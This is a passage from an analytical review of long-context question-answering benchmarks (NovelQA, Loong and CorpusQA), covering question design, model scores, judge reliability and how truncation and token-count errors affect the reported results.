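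The answer to a detail question is in one or two neighboring sentences, so detail questions are also single-hop in the usual sense. Counting them, about 65% of NovelQA's questions are single-hop. The table shows the seven aspects.

| Aspect | Questions | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Plot | 591 | What does Clarissa repair for the party in *Mrs Dalloway*? |
| Times (counting) | 463 | How many times has Kitty kissed Walter in *The Painted Veil*? |
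| Character | 422 | Who is Miss Beirne in *Dubliners*? |
| Meaning | 366 | Which chapter of *A Tale of Two Cities* has a sentence that means the same as a given paraphrase? |
| Setting | 264 | Where did Diana's cousins leave for the concert in *Anne of Green Gables*? |
| Relation | 165 | How are Jean Valjean and Ultime Fauchelevent related in *Les Misérables*? |
| Span | 34 | In which years do the earliest and latest events of *Tess of the d'Urbervilles* happen? |

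Relation questions often involve two names for one person. For example, a question on *Mansfield Park* asks how Miss Maria Ward and Lady Bertram are related. GPT-4 answered that they are sisters, but Lady Bertram is Maria Ward's married name.

### The first results

Models answered every question in two formats. In the generative format, they wrote a short answer, and GPT-4 judged it against the reference answer and the evidence. In the multiple-choice format, they picked from up to four options. GPT-4 wrote the wrong options, and the researchers checked them.

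The team compared the judge's marks with those of two people on 800 answers and found an average agreement (kappa) of 0.89. In a later test, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each marked both models' answers. Their marks differed by less than one point, and neither showed a bias toward its own answers.

The first five models in the table are from the 2024 paper, and the other four are from the version that Wang and colleagues published in 2025.

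| Model | Context window in tokens | Multiple choice (%) | Generative (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 71.8 | 46.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 200,000 | 71.1 | 53.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | 66.8 | 46.0 |
| InternLM2-20b | 200,000 | 49.2 | 32.4 |
| InternLM2-7b | 200,000 | 43.5 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200,000 | 77.9 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 128,000 | 71.9 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 128,000 | 69.4 | 51.5 |
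| Llama 3.1-8B | 128,000 | 62.3 | 42.7 |
| People | not applicable | 97.0 | 90.0 |

The text of the 2024 paper calls GPT-4 "the top performer" in the generative format, with 46.9%, but in the paper's table Claude 3 Sonnet scores almost seven points higher. That lead comes mostly from the copyrighted books. The official NovelQA leaderboard also lists separate scores for the public-domain books, where Claude 3 Sonnet scored 47.0% and GPT-4 45.8%.

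Guessing explains part of the difference in scores between the formats. If GPT-4 had answered 46.9% of the questions correctly without the options and picked at random from four options for the rest, it would have scored about 60% on multiple choice. Its actual score was 71.8%, so the options also helped it select correct answers that it could not produce on its own.

The human scores are based on only 100 questions about five novels. The readers wrote their own answers before seeing the options, so they had already thought about the questions when they took the multiple-choice test. Wang and colleagues don't break down the human scores by question type, so it is unclear whether people also find counting difficult.

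To save money, the team gave each model all the questions about a book at once, about 26 on average. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) estimates that asking GPT-4 each question separately would have cost about $2,590 instead of $100. When the paper repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 scored 67.8%, four points below the original result. A gap of a point or two between models on this test is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

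### How much of the multi-hop gap is counting

In the generative format, GPT-4 answered 63.9% of single-hop questions correctly and 32.8% of multi-hop ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to combine information across a long text. But 463 of the 807 multi-hop questions are counting questions, on which GPT-4 scored 21.2%.

The table separates these from the other multi-hop questions by weighting GPT-4's published scores by the number of questions in each group. The paper appears to have swapped the multiple-choice results for GPT-4 and InternLM2-20b, since the figures labeled InternLM2-20b average 71.8%, which is GPT-4's overall score. The table corrects for this.

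| Questions | Number | Generative (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All single-hop | 986 | 63.9 | 88.6 |
| All multi-hop | 807 | 32.8 | 60.2 |
| Multi-hop: counting | 463 | 21.2 | 45.8 |
| Multi-hop: everything else | 344 | about 49 | 79.7 |
| All detail | 512 | 37.6 | 57.6 |
| Detail: meaning | 206 | 12.9 | 30.1 |
| Detail: everything else | 306 | about 55 | 76.1 |

Without the counting questions, the gap between single-hop and multi-hop questions falls from 31 points to about 15 in the generative format, and from 28 to 9 on multiple choice. The gap also narrows for Claude 2.1 in the generative format, where its multi-hop score rises from 30.3% to about 48%.

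Some of the remaining gap is due to subject matter, because multi-hop questions are more often about relations and time spans, on which GPT-4 did poorly. Both classes include questions about character, plot, setting and meaning. On these four topics, GPT-4 scored about 57% on the multi-hop questions and would have scored about 64% on single-hop questions with a similar mix of topics. This comparison includes only 191 multi-hop questions, so the true gap could be several points larger or smaller.

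*NovelHopQA* (2025), which varies the number of reasoning steps in questions about passages from novels, supports a smaller estimate. With 64,000-token inputs, the average accuracy of seven models was about 12 points lower on four-step questions than on one-step questions.

Counting still tests reading, since the model has to find every occurrence of an event, but a near miss gets no credit. If an event happens ten times and a model independently notices each occurrence with 90% probability, it will find all ten only about 35% of the time. The model also has to decide what counts as an occurrence. One question asks how many letters Robert has written to his sister, and the options are 9, 10, 11 and 12. A reader who treats a letter and its continuation as one letter could easily be off by one.

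The prompt also made counting harder. It asked for answers of "only one or several words", so models could not list the occurrences before adding them up. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that writing out the steps can help models count.

Truncation probably also caused some of the errors. The team cut the end off any book that exceeded a model's window, which for GPT-4 removed about 18% of the evidence. In one of the paper's examples of miscounting, GPT-4 answered that the phrase "take away another man" appears once in Anthony Trollope's *Can You Forgive Her?*, when it appears twice. The novel is more than 300,000 words long, so GPT-4 received less than a third of it and may have counted correctly in that part. In another example, GPT-4 answered that Percy Grimm does not appear in William Faulkner's *Light in August*. Wang and colleagues count this as an overlooked detail, but Grimm enters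 near the end of the book, which truncation may have removed.

The team also tested whether multi-hop questions become harder as their evidence is spread further apart. For GPT-4, the rank correlation between accuracy and the greatest distance between pieces of evidence was −0.25, where −1 would mean that accuracy always falls as distance grows. For the three other models, it was between −0.18 and −0.23. This is weak evidence that distance itself matters, because questions about events that recur throughout a book have widely spread evidence but also require counting. Widely spread evidence is also more likely to extend past the point where the text is truncated.

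### Detail questions about meaning

In the generative format, GPT-4 scored only 12.9% on detail questions about meaning, its lowest result for any combination of class and aspect. On multiple-choice versions of these questions, it scored 30.1%, barely better than guessing. Its generative score on the other detail questions was about 55%, so it had much less trouble with minor facts in general.

Meaning questions cover two different tasks. Some ask what a symbol or metaphor stands for, and others paraphrase a sentence and ask which chapter contains the original, as in the *Tale of Two Cities* example. The second kind fits the detail class better, because the sentence can be unimportant to the plot. It probably also accounts for most of the low score.

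Such a question is harder than its label suggests because the model has to recognize one sentence among thousands from a paraphrase that may share few words with it, then work out the chapter from a heading that can be many pages earlier. A model could understand the sentence and still name the wrong chapter, although Wang and colleagues describe these questions as tests of interpretation. They also found that models sometimes invented a sentence that is not in the book.

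### Asking models to quote their evidence

A model can answer correctly without finding the right passage, especially since many of the books are famous enough to be in its training data. Wang and colleagues therefore asked four models to answer the questions again and quote the sentences that supported each answer. GPT-4 compared these quotations with the students' evidence and scored them out of 100 for correctness (how well they match that evidence), relevance (whether they fit the answer) and sufficiency (whether they are enough to support it).

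| Model | Correctness | Relevance | Sufficiency | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 29.5 | 38.1 | 27.7 | 31.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 23.5 | 29.1 | 22.3 | 25.0 |
| InternLM2-20b | 6.4 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| InternLM2-7b | 2.1 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

Wang and colleagues note that models often did not follow the instructions, which produced many zeros, so the low marks do not show that the models failed to find the evidence. After reading up to 200,000 tokens, each model had to answer all the questions about a book in one response, with exact quotations and a fixed layout. The two InternLM2 models frequently filled the space for evidence with meaningless placeholders. InternLM2-7b answered 30.9% of the questions correctly in the main generative test, so its average of 2.6 here probably reflects trouble following the format more than poor reading.

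The marks would be more informative if the team had reported how many responses followed the format and averaged the marks for those responses separately. Even then, a model could lose marks for quoting a different passage that supports the answer equally well. Counting questions are also a problem because full evidence can require a dozen quotations.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

In March 2026, the official leaderboard still listed only models from 2024 or earlier, with Claude 3 Sonnet first in the generative format and GPT-4 first on multiple choice.

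The most recent results are in *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on NovelQA and three other sets of questions about whole books, including *SagaScale* (2026). Models wrote their own answers, and Qwen3-235B judged them. Some models received as much of the book as their context windows allowed, while others used search tools to find and read passages in several steps. The team trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, to search and take notes, and named the trained version MEMENTO.

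| Model | Access to the book | NovelQA score (%) |
|---|---|---:|
| GLM-5.3 | Search tools | 72.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | Window of 1 million tokens | 71.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Window of 232,000 tokens | 67.0 |
| MEMENTO | Search tools | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Search tools | 39.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Window of 40,000 tokens | 29.8 |

GPT-5.5 answered at most 100 of the questions because of the cost, so its score could easily be off by several points. With the search tools, it scored only 19.2%, mainly because it rarely gave its final answer in the required format. The same problem spoiled the evidence test in 2024.

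GLM-5.3 scored about ten points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but 18 points below the human score. The comparison with Claude is rough because the judges and prompts differ. Other recent results are lower. Ou and Lapata tested their plot-outline method on 2,177 of the questions, and Qwen3-235B scored 60.3% with it, compared with 58.1% for a rival method. The 60.3% score is about nine points below its result on the LiteraryQA books.

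These overall scores don't show which questions the models still get wrong. Questions that ask for a count and detail questions about meaning make up 29% of NovelQA, so a model that failed all of them and answered everything else correctly would score 71%, almost the same as GLM-5.3. Unless GLM-5.3 failed nearly all of these questions, some of its errors must be on other kinds, but a model could score in the low seventies and still answer questions about plots and characters very well.

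In *Tagging-Augmented Generation*, Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (2025) report scores by complexity class. They shortened books that exceeded the models' 200,000-token context windows, dropped questions about the missing parts, and used multiple choice for the remaining 1,035 questions.

| Model | Single-hop (%) | Multi-hop (%) | Detail (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9 | 48.7 | 73.4 |
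| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.1 | 56.7 | 84.1 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did almost as well on detail questions as on single-hop ones, but its multi-hop score was 33 points lower. Truncation can't explain much of that gap, because the team had removed the questions it affected. Marking names, places, dates and similar items in the text raised the multi-hop score only from 56.7% to 57.0%. Counting remains a likely cause, since a model with labels that make Kitty and Walter easier to find must still count how many times they kissed.

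## Loong: questions spread across many real documents

NovelQA gives a model one long book, but many practical reading tasks involve several documents, such as comparing the annual reports of competing companies. *Leave No Document Behind* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced Loong, a benchmark for such tasks. The input for each question is a set of financial reports, court judgments or academic papers, with 11 documents on average.

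Loong's team objected to benchmarks that lengthen inputs with irrelevant text, as LV-Eval does. Loong's inputs are longer when a question covers more documents or longer ones. A short item might contain one report from each of three pump makers and a question about which had the highest revenue. A long item might have the same question about 12 makers, which requires more evidence, whereas an LV-Eval question requires the same evidence at every length.

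### Documents and length sets

Loong draws on 574 financial reports, 629 judgments and 764 papers, mostly from 2024. The reports come from official sites for US and Chinese company filings, the judgments from a Chinese court database, and the papers from arXiv. Each of the 1,600 questions comes with about 11 documents, so the average document appears in roughly nine inputs.

Loong has 700 questions about financial reports, 500 about judgments and 400 about papers. All the judgments are in Chinese and all the papers are in English, while the financial reports are in both languages. Overall, 905 questions are in Chinese and 695 are in English.

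| Input length in tokens | Questions | Average length |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 to 50,000 | 323 | 37,800 |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | 564 | 75,600 |
| 100,000 to 200,000 | 481 | 138,900 |
| 200,000 to 250,000 | 232 | 233,900 |

### The four tasks

| Task | What the model has to do | Questions |
|---|---|---:|
| Spotlight locating | Find a fact or case in one document | 250 |
| Comparison | List values in order | 87 |
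| | Find the highest or lowest value | 143 |
| | Find everything within a given range | 70 |
| Clustering | Group companies by a figure or description | 250 |
| | Separate the papers that a given paper cites from those that cite it | 270 |
| | Sort judgments by type of case | 121 |
| Chain of reasoning | Describe a change over time | 100 |
| | Find the longest chain of citations | 130 |
| | Match the facts of cases with their outcomes | 113 |
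| | Put judgments in the order of a list of case types | 66 |

Spotlight locating is the simplest task. In one example, the model receives several judgments and has to find the one about the crime of endangering public security. The answer is "Judgment Document 5".

A comparison question needs the same kind of fact from several documents. One such question asks for each company's cash and cash equivalents in ascending order. The answer is $1,273 thousand, $1,360 thousand and $9,364 thousand. The model has to find the right line in each report and sort the figures.

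In clustering, the model assigns documents to groups. In one question, the groups are companies with fewer than 10 million shares outstanding and companies with 10 million or more. GSE Systems and Cross Timbers Royalty Trust belong in the first group, and Hugoton Royalty Trust in the second.

Chain-of-reasoning questions depend on how the documents are connected. One asks how the share capital of the company Arvana changed from 2021 to 2024. The model has to put four annual figures in date order and recognize that they rise each year, from $4,611 to $107,847. Another asks for a chain of citations. A paper on tracking what students know cites one on the difficulty of training a type of neural network, which in turn cites one on machine translation. The model has to find all three and list each paper before the one that cites it, starting with the paper on machine translation.

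### Whether every document matters

Each of the 250 spotlight questions, about a sixth of the benchmark, depends on only one document. Wang and colleagues call the other documents in this task "noise texts". These are distractors like those in LV-Eval, although they resemble the right document more closely. Wang and colleagues also write that "ignoring any document will lead to the failure of the answer", and *SPD-RAG* (2026) repeats the claim that every document is relevant, but this is wrong for the spotlight questions.

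The claim is also too strong for some of the other tasks. If a model overlooks one of 11 reports at random, it can still name the company with the highest value in ten cases out of eleven. In the example of putting judgments in order, the answer includes only documents 3, 1, 4 and 6, so a model can skip documents 2 and 5 and still answer correctly, although it would have to read them to rule them out. The claim is most accurate for questions that require listing or grouping every company, because skipping a report leaves a company out of the answer.

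A model may also need only a small part of each document. All 400 questions about academic papers concern citations, so the titles and reference lists contain most of the evidence. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that could search three papers stored as files. The model searched two of the papers for the name of the third, OpenMoE, and found it in a reference list. It then read the first 1,000 characters of the citing paper to check its title. The three papers total about 138,000 characters, most of which have no bearing on which paper cites which.

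### How GPT-4o helped to make the questions

Writing questions directly from 11 long financial reports would have been slow, so Wang and colleagues first reduced the reports to a set of values. People chose hundreds of attributes, such as total shares outstanding, and GPT-4o extracted the value of each. The team then used fixed templates to produce some questions from these values and had GPT-4o write the others, along with their answers.

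The judgments and papers needed less extraction. The court database already sorts judgments by type of case, and a program separated the facts in each judgment from the verdict. For the papers, the team used citation records from the search engine Semantic Scholar and the papers' own bibliography files.

The team had GPT-4o give evidence for its answers and check them against the original text. Specialists in finance, law and academic research then compared the questions and answers with the documents. The team kept 1,600 of 2,814 items. It made this selection partly to balance task types, languages and lengths, so the number of dropped items isn't a count of faulty ones.

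GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, which could have biased the results. If it took a figure from the wrong column of a balance sheet and the specialists missed the error, the wrong figure would become the reference answer. GPT-4o could then get full marks by repeating its mistake, while a model that read the table correctly would lose marks. The selection of questions may also favor GPT-4o, because attributes it often misreads are less likely to pass the checks.

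This risk mainly affects the financial questions. Any advantage GPT-4o had was not enough to put it first overall. Comparing scores by type of document would be a better test, because a bias should raise GPT-4o's scores on financial reports more than on judgments or papers, but Wang and colleagues don't break down the scores this way.

### Two scores and the 2024 results

GPT-4 judged each answer against the reference and gave it a mark out of 100 for accuracy, completeness and the absence of invented content. Loong reports the average mark and the perfect rate, the share of answers that received 100. The judge's instructions don't specify how many marks to deduct when one company is missing from a list, so the average depends a lot on the judge. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that GPT-4 agrees well with human markers, but they did not test this agreement on answers to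 Loong's questions.

The table gives the average mark, followed by the perfect rate.

| Model | Spotlight locating | Comparison | Clustering | Chain of reasoning | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.0 / 56% | 49.9 / 27% | 44.1 / 9% | 65.0 / 37% | 55.4 / 27% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 / 62% | 50.5 / 28% | 44.3 / 9% | 58.0 / 28% | 53.5 / 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.5 / 49% | 54.2 / 35% | 45.8 / 7% | 43.9 / 25% | 48.9 / 23% |
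| Claude 3 Haiku | 68.7 / 59% | 42.1 / 21% | 35.0 / 2% | 47.6 / 17% | 44.9 / 19% |
| Qwen2-72B | 54.2 / 36% | 42.4 / 20% | 36.7 / 4% | 47.8 / 18% | 43.3 / 15% |

Gemini's small lead comes from inputs above 100,000 tokens. Many of these were too long for GPT-4o's 128,000-token window, so the testers had to leave out whole documents. The spotlight questions also raise the overall scores. Without them, Gemini's average is about 52 and GPT-4o's is about 50.

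Clustering has by far the lowest perfect rates, partly because each answer has many parts and one mistake spoils the whole answer, as in NovelQA's counting questions. A model that placed each of 11 documents correctly 80% of the time would have a perfect rate of about 9%, the same as Gemini and GPT-4o. Their average marks of 44 suggest that they placed documents less accurately than this, or that the judge deducted heavily for each mistake. Wang and colleagues report no human score, so it is unclear how often a careful person would group the documents perfectly.

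### Newer results on Loong

In 2026, Belcak and colleagues tested two newer models on all 1,600 questions. They compared giving each model the whole input at once with having it search the documents as files and read selected passages. For file search, the table shows each model's best result from three settings, whose average scores differed by less than two points.

| Model | Whole input | Searching files |
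|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.3 / 44% | 84.6 / 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1 / 39% | 80.2 / 54% |

Even with the whole input, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 24 points more than Gemini did in 2024. A different judge could explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it. Stronger models than these two were available by November 2026, so 84.6 is unlikely to be the highest score models can reach.

Belcak and colleagues argue that models don't need long inputs to answer such questions. But some of the gain from searching files may come from working through the question in steps. Given the whole input, Opus wrote only about 190 tokens per question and GPT-5.6 Sol about 60, too few for much written reasoning. When they searched files, they wrote about 3,400 and 3,900. Some of Opus's gain may also come from the longest inputs, which exceed its 200,000-token window.

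In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) changed the test by using GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, counting only answers with full marks as correct, and dropping the shortest inputs, which left 1,277 questions. Their scores are therefore comparable with perfect rates, not average marks.

The R3Con system first has a model write a note on what each document contributes to the question. The model then rereads each document along with the notes on all the others, because one document can make a detail in another relevant. In the paper's example from *Dracula*, a newspaper reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's wheel, and the captain's log shows who it was. Finally, the model designs a table or other structure that suits the question, fills it from the documents, and writes short programs to work out the answer.

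The table compares R3Con with three other methods. CodeAgent writes programs to examine the documents, and a recursive language model can call copies of itself to work on parts of the task. RAPTOR is the retrieval method that others had tested on QuALITY. All four used the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, so the differences come mainly from the methods.

| Method | Spotlight locating (%) | Comparison (%) | Clustering (%) | Chain of reasoning (%) | Overall (%) |
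|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R3Con | 66.0 | 50.0 | 23.3 | 33.7 | 37.4 |
| CodeAgent | 63.5 | 45.3 | 12.9 | 22.8 | 29.0 |
| Recursive language model | 61.1 | 45.2 | 15.3 | 19.7 | 29.0 |
| RAPTOR | 51.3 | 16.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 12.1 |

R3Con's lead is small on spotlight locating and larger on clustering and chain of reasoning, where a model has to combine more documents. The notes matter more than the table, since the overall score fell to 24.0% without the notes, compared with 33.0% without the structuring step. On the same three length sets, Gemini 1.5 Pro's perfect rate in 2024 was about 25%, although with a different judge.

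Other recent scores look much higher but are hard to compare. *SLIDERS* (2026), a system that collects evidence from documents in a database, reports 84.4 on Loong. *EnSI-RAG* (2026) compares its own system's scores with those in *SLIDERS*, but it uses only 177 questions and warns that the two question sets may differ. The choice of measure can also make a large difference. The same answers from GPT-5.6 Sol score 79.3 on one measure and 44% on another.

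Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) concentrate on the financial questions in *Long-Document QA with Chain-of-Structured-Thought and Fine-Tuned SLMs*. They trained small models to organize evidence into a table, a graph or selected passages. A model with 7 billion parameters trained this way slightly outperformed GPT-4o on these questions. GPT-4o also helped to make the reference answers and judged the results, including its own.

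### CorpusQA: collections of up to 10 million tokens

Leading models can now take in any of Loong's inputs at once. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore built much larger collections for *CorpusQA*, using company reports and documents about universities and real estate. CorpusQA has 329 questions at each of four maximum input lengths (128,000, 1 million, 4 million and 10 million tokens). The inputs average about 92,500, 905,000, 3.7 million and 7.8 million tokens, respectively.

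The team made the questions in six steps.

1. They collected documents with many tables and figures, and discarded those shorter than 10,240 tokens.
2. Three language models extracted each required value several times. The team kept a value only if most of the results agreed, and discarded the whole document if any value had no clear majority.
3. People wrote question templates, and a language model reworded and expanded them.
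4. A program combined the values from all the documents into one table.
5. A language model translated each question into SQL, a language for querying databases, and a program ran the query on the table to get the answer.
6. The team joined the original documents into one long input and added the question.

An easy question asks for the five universities with the highest enrollment. A medium one asks which universities have a graduation rate above 90% and fewer than 5,000 undergraduates. A hard one asks which universities, among those that admit fewer than half of their applicants, have a graduation rate more than 15 percentage points above that group's average. The model has to find the admission and graduation rates of every university before it can make that comparison.

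Lu and colleagues describe the answers as 100% accurate, but an answer can still be wrong if an extracted value or the SQL query is wrong. They checked 1,000 sets of extracted values in each of two areas. People initially agreed with 94.1% of the sets in one area and 99.0% in the other, and a second review found that the models had been right in every disputed case. The values are therefore probably very reliable. Lu and colleagues report no such check of the SQL queries. The rule in step 2 removes documents that were hard for the three models to read, so the remaining ones may be easier than an ordinary collection.

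Lu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether each answer matched the reference answer. Models read the whole input when it fitted into their context windows. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also tested as a "memory agent", which read the documents in chunks and kept updating a short set of notes, and with retrieval, which gave it only selected passages.

| System | 128,000 tokens (%) | 1 million (%) | 4 million (%) | 10 million (%) |
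|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, whole input | 82.0 | not tested | too long | too long |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole input | 80.2 | 50.7 | too long | too long |
| MiniMax-M1, whole input | 71.0 | 11.6 | too long | too long |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, memory agent | 67.6 | 45.0 | 22.1 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, retrieval | 55.9 | 17.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Lu and colleagues recommend memory agents over longer context windows. Their results support this only for collections too large for any window, since Gemini scored higher with the whole input at both smaller sizes. The retrieval scores at 4 and 10 million tokens are also lower than they had to be, because in most areas the search program returned fewer passages than there were documents. This made questions that depended on every document impossible to answer.

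The team also gave a human expert 12 questions at each size, with up to 90 minutes for each question. The expert answered 75% correctly at 128,000 tokens, 50% at 1 million, and none at the two larger sizes, which Lu and colleagues call "superhuman". Those zero scores reflect the time limit more than the difficulty of the reasoning, because nobody can read 4 million tokens, or about 3 million words, in 90 minutes.

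Scores at 1 million tokens rose within months. R3Con reached 70.6% in tests by Theologitis and colleagues, again with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge. Claude Code, which could search the documents as files, scored 67% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 70% with Claude Sonnet 5. With only 329 questions, the gap between 70% and 70.6% is too small to show which is better, but R3Con cost $439 to run, compared with $1,625 for Claude Code with Sonnet 5.

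R3Con's approach suits CorpusQA particularly well because every answer in the benchmark was calculated from a table, and R3Con can rebuild much of that table from the documents. It scored 82% on finance and 76% on education but only 41% on real estate, so rebuilding the table is evidently still difficult for some kinds of document. CorpusQA therefore mainly tests whether a system can extract the same facts from many documents and calculate with them. A model could do this well without being able to follow an argument from one document to the next.

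## What a fall in score with longer input shows

Models score lower on LV-Eval and Loong when inputs are longer, and lower on NovelQA when the evidence comes later in the book. Such a fall can have three causes. The tester may have cut out the evidence to make the input fit, so the model never received it. The model may have received the evidence and failed to use it. Or the questions about longer texts may be harder. Only the second is a weakness in reading long texts. To tell the causes apart, one needs to know how many tokens the input has, how many the model can take in, and which part the tester removed.

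### Words, tokens and characters

NovelQA and Loong measure length in tokens, LooGLE gives both words and tokens, and LV-Eval counts words in English and characters in Chinese. Context windows are measured in tokens, so an LV-Eval input of 128,000 English words doesn't fit into a window of 128,000 tokens.

Several published figures can be used to convert between words and tokens. In the NovelQA paper, Wang and colleagues equate 50,000 words with about 67,000 tokens. Li and colleagues counted both words and tokens for LooGLE's documents. Yuan and colleagues include punctuation marks in their word counts, so their average for LooGLE is 21,247 words, compared with Li and colleagues' 19,367. The higher word count gives fewer tokens per word. Sheng and colleagues published what they describe as token counts for LV-Eval's English inputs.

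| Basis of the estimate | Tokens per word | Tokens in 128,000 words |
|---|---:|---:|
| NovelQA's conversion | 1.34 | 172,000 |
| LooGLE's scripts | 1.28 | 164,000 |
| LooGLE's Wikipedia articles | 1.19 | 153,000 |
| All LooGLE documents, with punctuation counted as words | 1.13 | 145,000 |
| Sheng and colleagues' count for LV-Eval | 5.43 | 695,000 |

The first four estimates agree fairly well, but the last is more than four times as high. Sheng and colleagues probably counted characters by mistake, since an English word has about five letters. Their counts for three models are also almost identical, at 695,415, 695,436 and 695,590. Each model divides text into tokens differently, so real counts should differ much more. For a set of NarrativeQA questions, the same paper gives an average of 29,869 tokens for Llama 3 and 36,038 for Vicuna, 21% more.

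The number of tokens needed to run LV-Eval supports the same conclusion. A full run in both languages takes about 700 million tokens, but the English inputs alone would take 2.2 billion by Sheng and colleagues' counts.

The error matters because their count for the longest English inputs is 1.35 million tokens, too long even for a million-token window. The other ratios give about 290,000 to 340,000 tokens.

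Chinese needs a separate conversion to tokens, because a Chinese word often has two or more characters and the number of characters per token varies between models. LV-Eval's Chinese and English inputs of the same nominal length can therefore take up very different shares of a context window.

### What testers remove when an input does not fit

| Benchmark | Part removed | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
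| NovelQA | The end of the book | The model never reads the later chapters |
| LooGLE | The middle of the document | The model keeps the opening and the conclusion |
| LV-Eval | The middle of the input | The model loses whichever passages the shuffling put there |
| Loong | Whole documents | The model reads some documents in full and others not at all |

Li and colleagues cut the middle of the input because earlier research had found that models use information best when it is near the beginning or end. This favors the models, because it removes the text they would probably have used least well.

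LV-Eval's documents are in random order, so which part the testers cut makes little difference on average. It matters more in a novel. Three quarters of NovelQA's evidence lies in the first 100,000 tokens, so cutting the end removes a smaller share of the evidence than of the text.

Loong adds documents one at a time and skips any that would make the input too long, so a short document may be included after a longer one earlier in the list has been skipped. This avoids cutting a balance sheet in half, but it can leave part of the context window empty.

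The longest set of Loong inputs averages 233,900 tokens, so a model with a 128,000-token window can process at most 55% of an average input (128,000 / 233,900). The real share is probably lower. If an input consists of 11 documents of about 21,300 tokens each, six take up 127,600 tokens, which leaves only 400 for the instructions, the question and the answer. The model would probably receive five documents, or 45% of the text.

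Wrong answers sometimes show that evidence was missing from the input. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 with an 8,000-token window often answered LooGLE's long-dependency questions by writing that the text did not provide the information. That may have been true of the shortened text, but it counted as an error.

### Evidence before and after token 100,000 in NovelQA

Wang and colleagues divided NovelQA's results by where the evidence starts. The table gives accuracy when models wrote their own answers.

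| Model | Context window in tokens | Evidence before token 100,000 (%) | Evidence after token 100,000 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 53.6 | 32.0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | 62.0 | 30.6 |
| InternLM2-20b | 200,000 | 37.7 | 21.1 |
| InternLM2-7b | 200,000 | 37.7 | 18.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models have trouble using information after token 100,000. For GPT-4, truncation could explain the whole fall in score, because it removed about 18% of all the evidence, or roughly three quarters of the evidence after that point.

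If GPT-4 read the remaining quarter as well as it read the early chapters, that quarter would contribute about 14 points to its score on late evidence. To reach 32.0%, GPT-4 would then have to answer about 24% of the other questions correctly without seeing their evidence. This is plausible, since it answered 34.3% of all NovelQA questions correctly without any of the text.

Missing evidence doesn't fully explain the fall in Claude 2.1's score, because its larger window held about 70% of the late evidence. If Claude had used that evidence as accurately as it used the early chapters, it would have scored at least 43%, even if it had failed every question whose evidence was missing. It scored 30.6%, so at least 12 points of the fall must have another cause.

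That cause may not be length. Questions with late evidence come only from the longer books, and more of them may be about counting or other difficult subjects. The published figures are also inconsistent. If every question belongs to one of the two groups, GPT-4's scores imply that 69% of the questions have early evidence, while Claude's imply 49%. Both models answered the same questions, so the groups must have differed between models or left some questions out. The falls are large enough that they are probably real, but their exact size is uncertain.

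Results on the shorter novels, those of 65,000 to 100,000 tokens, are better evidence because the whole book fits into every model's context window, which rules out truncation as the cause. On multiple-choice questions about these books, GPT-4 and both InternLM2 models did worse when the passage supporting the answer was in the middle than when it was near the beginning or end.

In novels of more than 100,000 tokens, models were generally less accurate on questions about passages near the end. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had seen few texts of this length in training. A simpler explanation for GPT-4 is that the end of the novel was often missing from its input.

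### Loong's four length sets

Models also scored lower on Loong's longer inputs. The table gives average scores out of 100 from the Loong paper, in which Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, with a 128,000-token window, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a 1,000,000-token window.

| Model and task | 10,000 to 50,000 tokens | 50,000 to 100,000 | 100,000 to 200,000 | 200,000 to 250,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
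| GPT-4o, all tasks | 70.4 | 58.4 | 47.0 | 31.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, all tasks | 63.4 | 55.6 | 52.1 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4o, spotlight locating | 85.7 | 86.8 | 74.8 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, spotlight locating | 75.0 | 76.5 | 81.3 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4o, clustering | 57.0 | 47.8 | 38.7 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, clustering | 56.2 | 44.6 | 39.9 | 36.5 |

From the shortest set to the longest, GPT-4o lost 39 points and Gemini lost 13. Gemini received every document in full, so its loss roughly shows how much harder the longer sets are when nothing is missing. Both models could read the first two sets in full, and they lost similar amounts from the first to the second. From the second set to the longest, GPT-4o lost another 27 points and Gemini lost 5. Most of GPT-4o's extra loss therefore probably comes from documents it never received, although Gemini may also handle long inputs better.

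In the Loong paper, Wang and colleagues interpret the early part of the fall differently. GPT-4o's score already drops by 12 points between the first two sets, which are well within its context window, so they conclude that its real limit is much lower than the advertised one. They advise developers to train models on texts longer than the window they want to offer.

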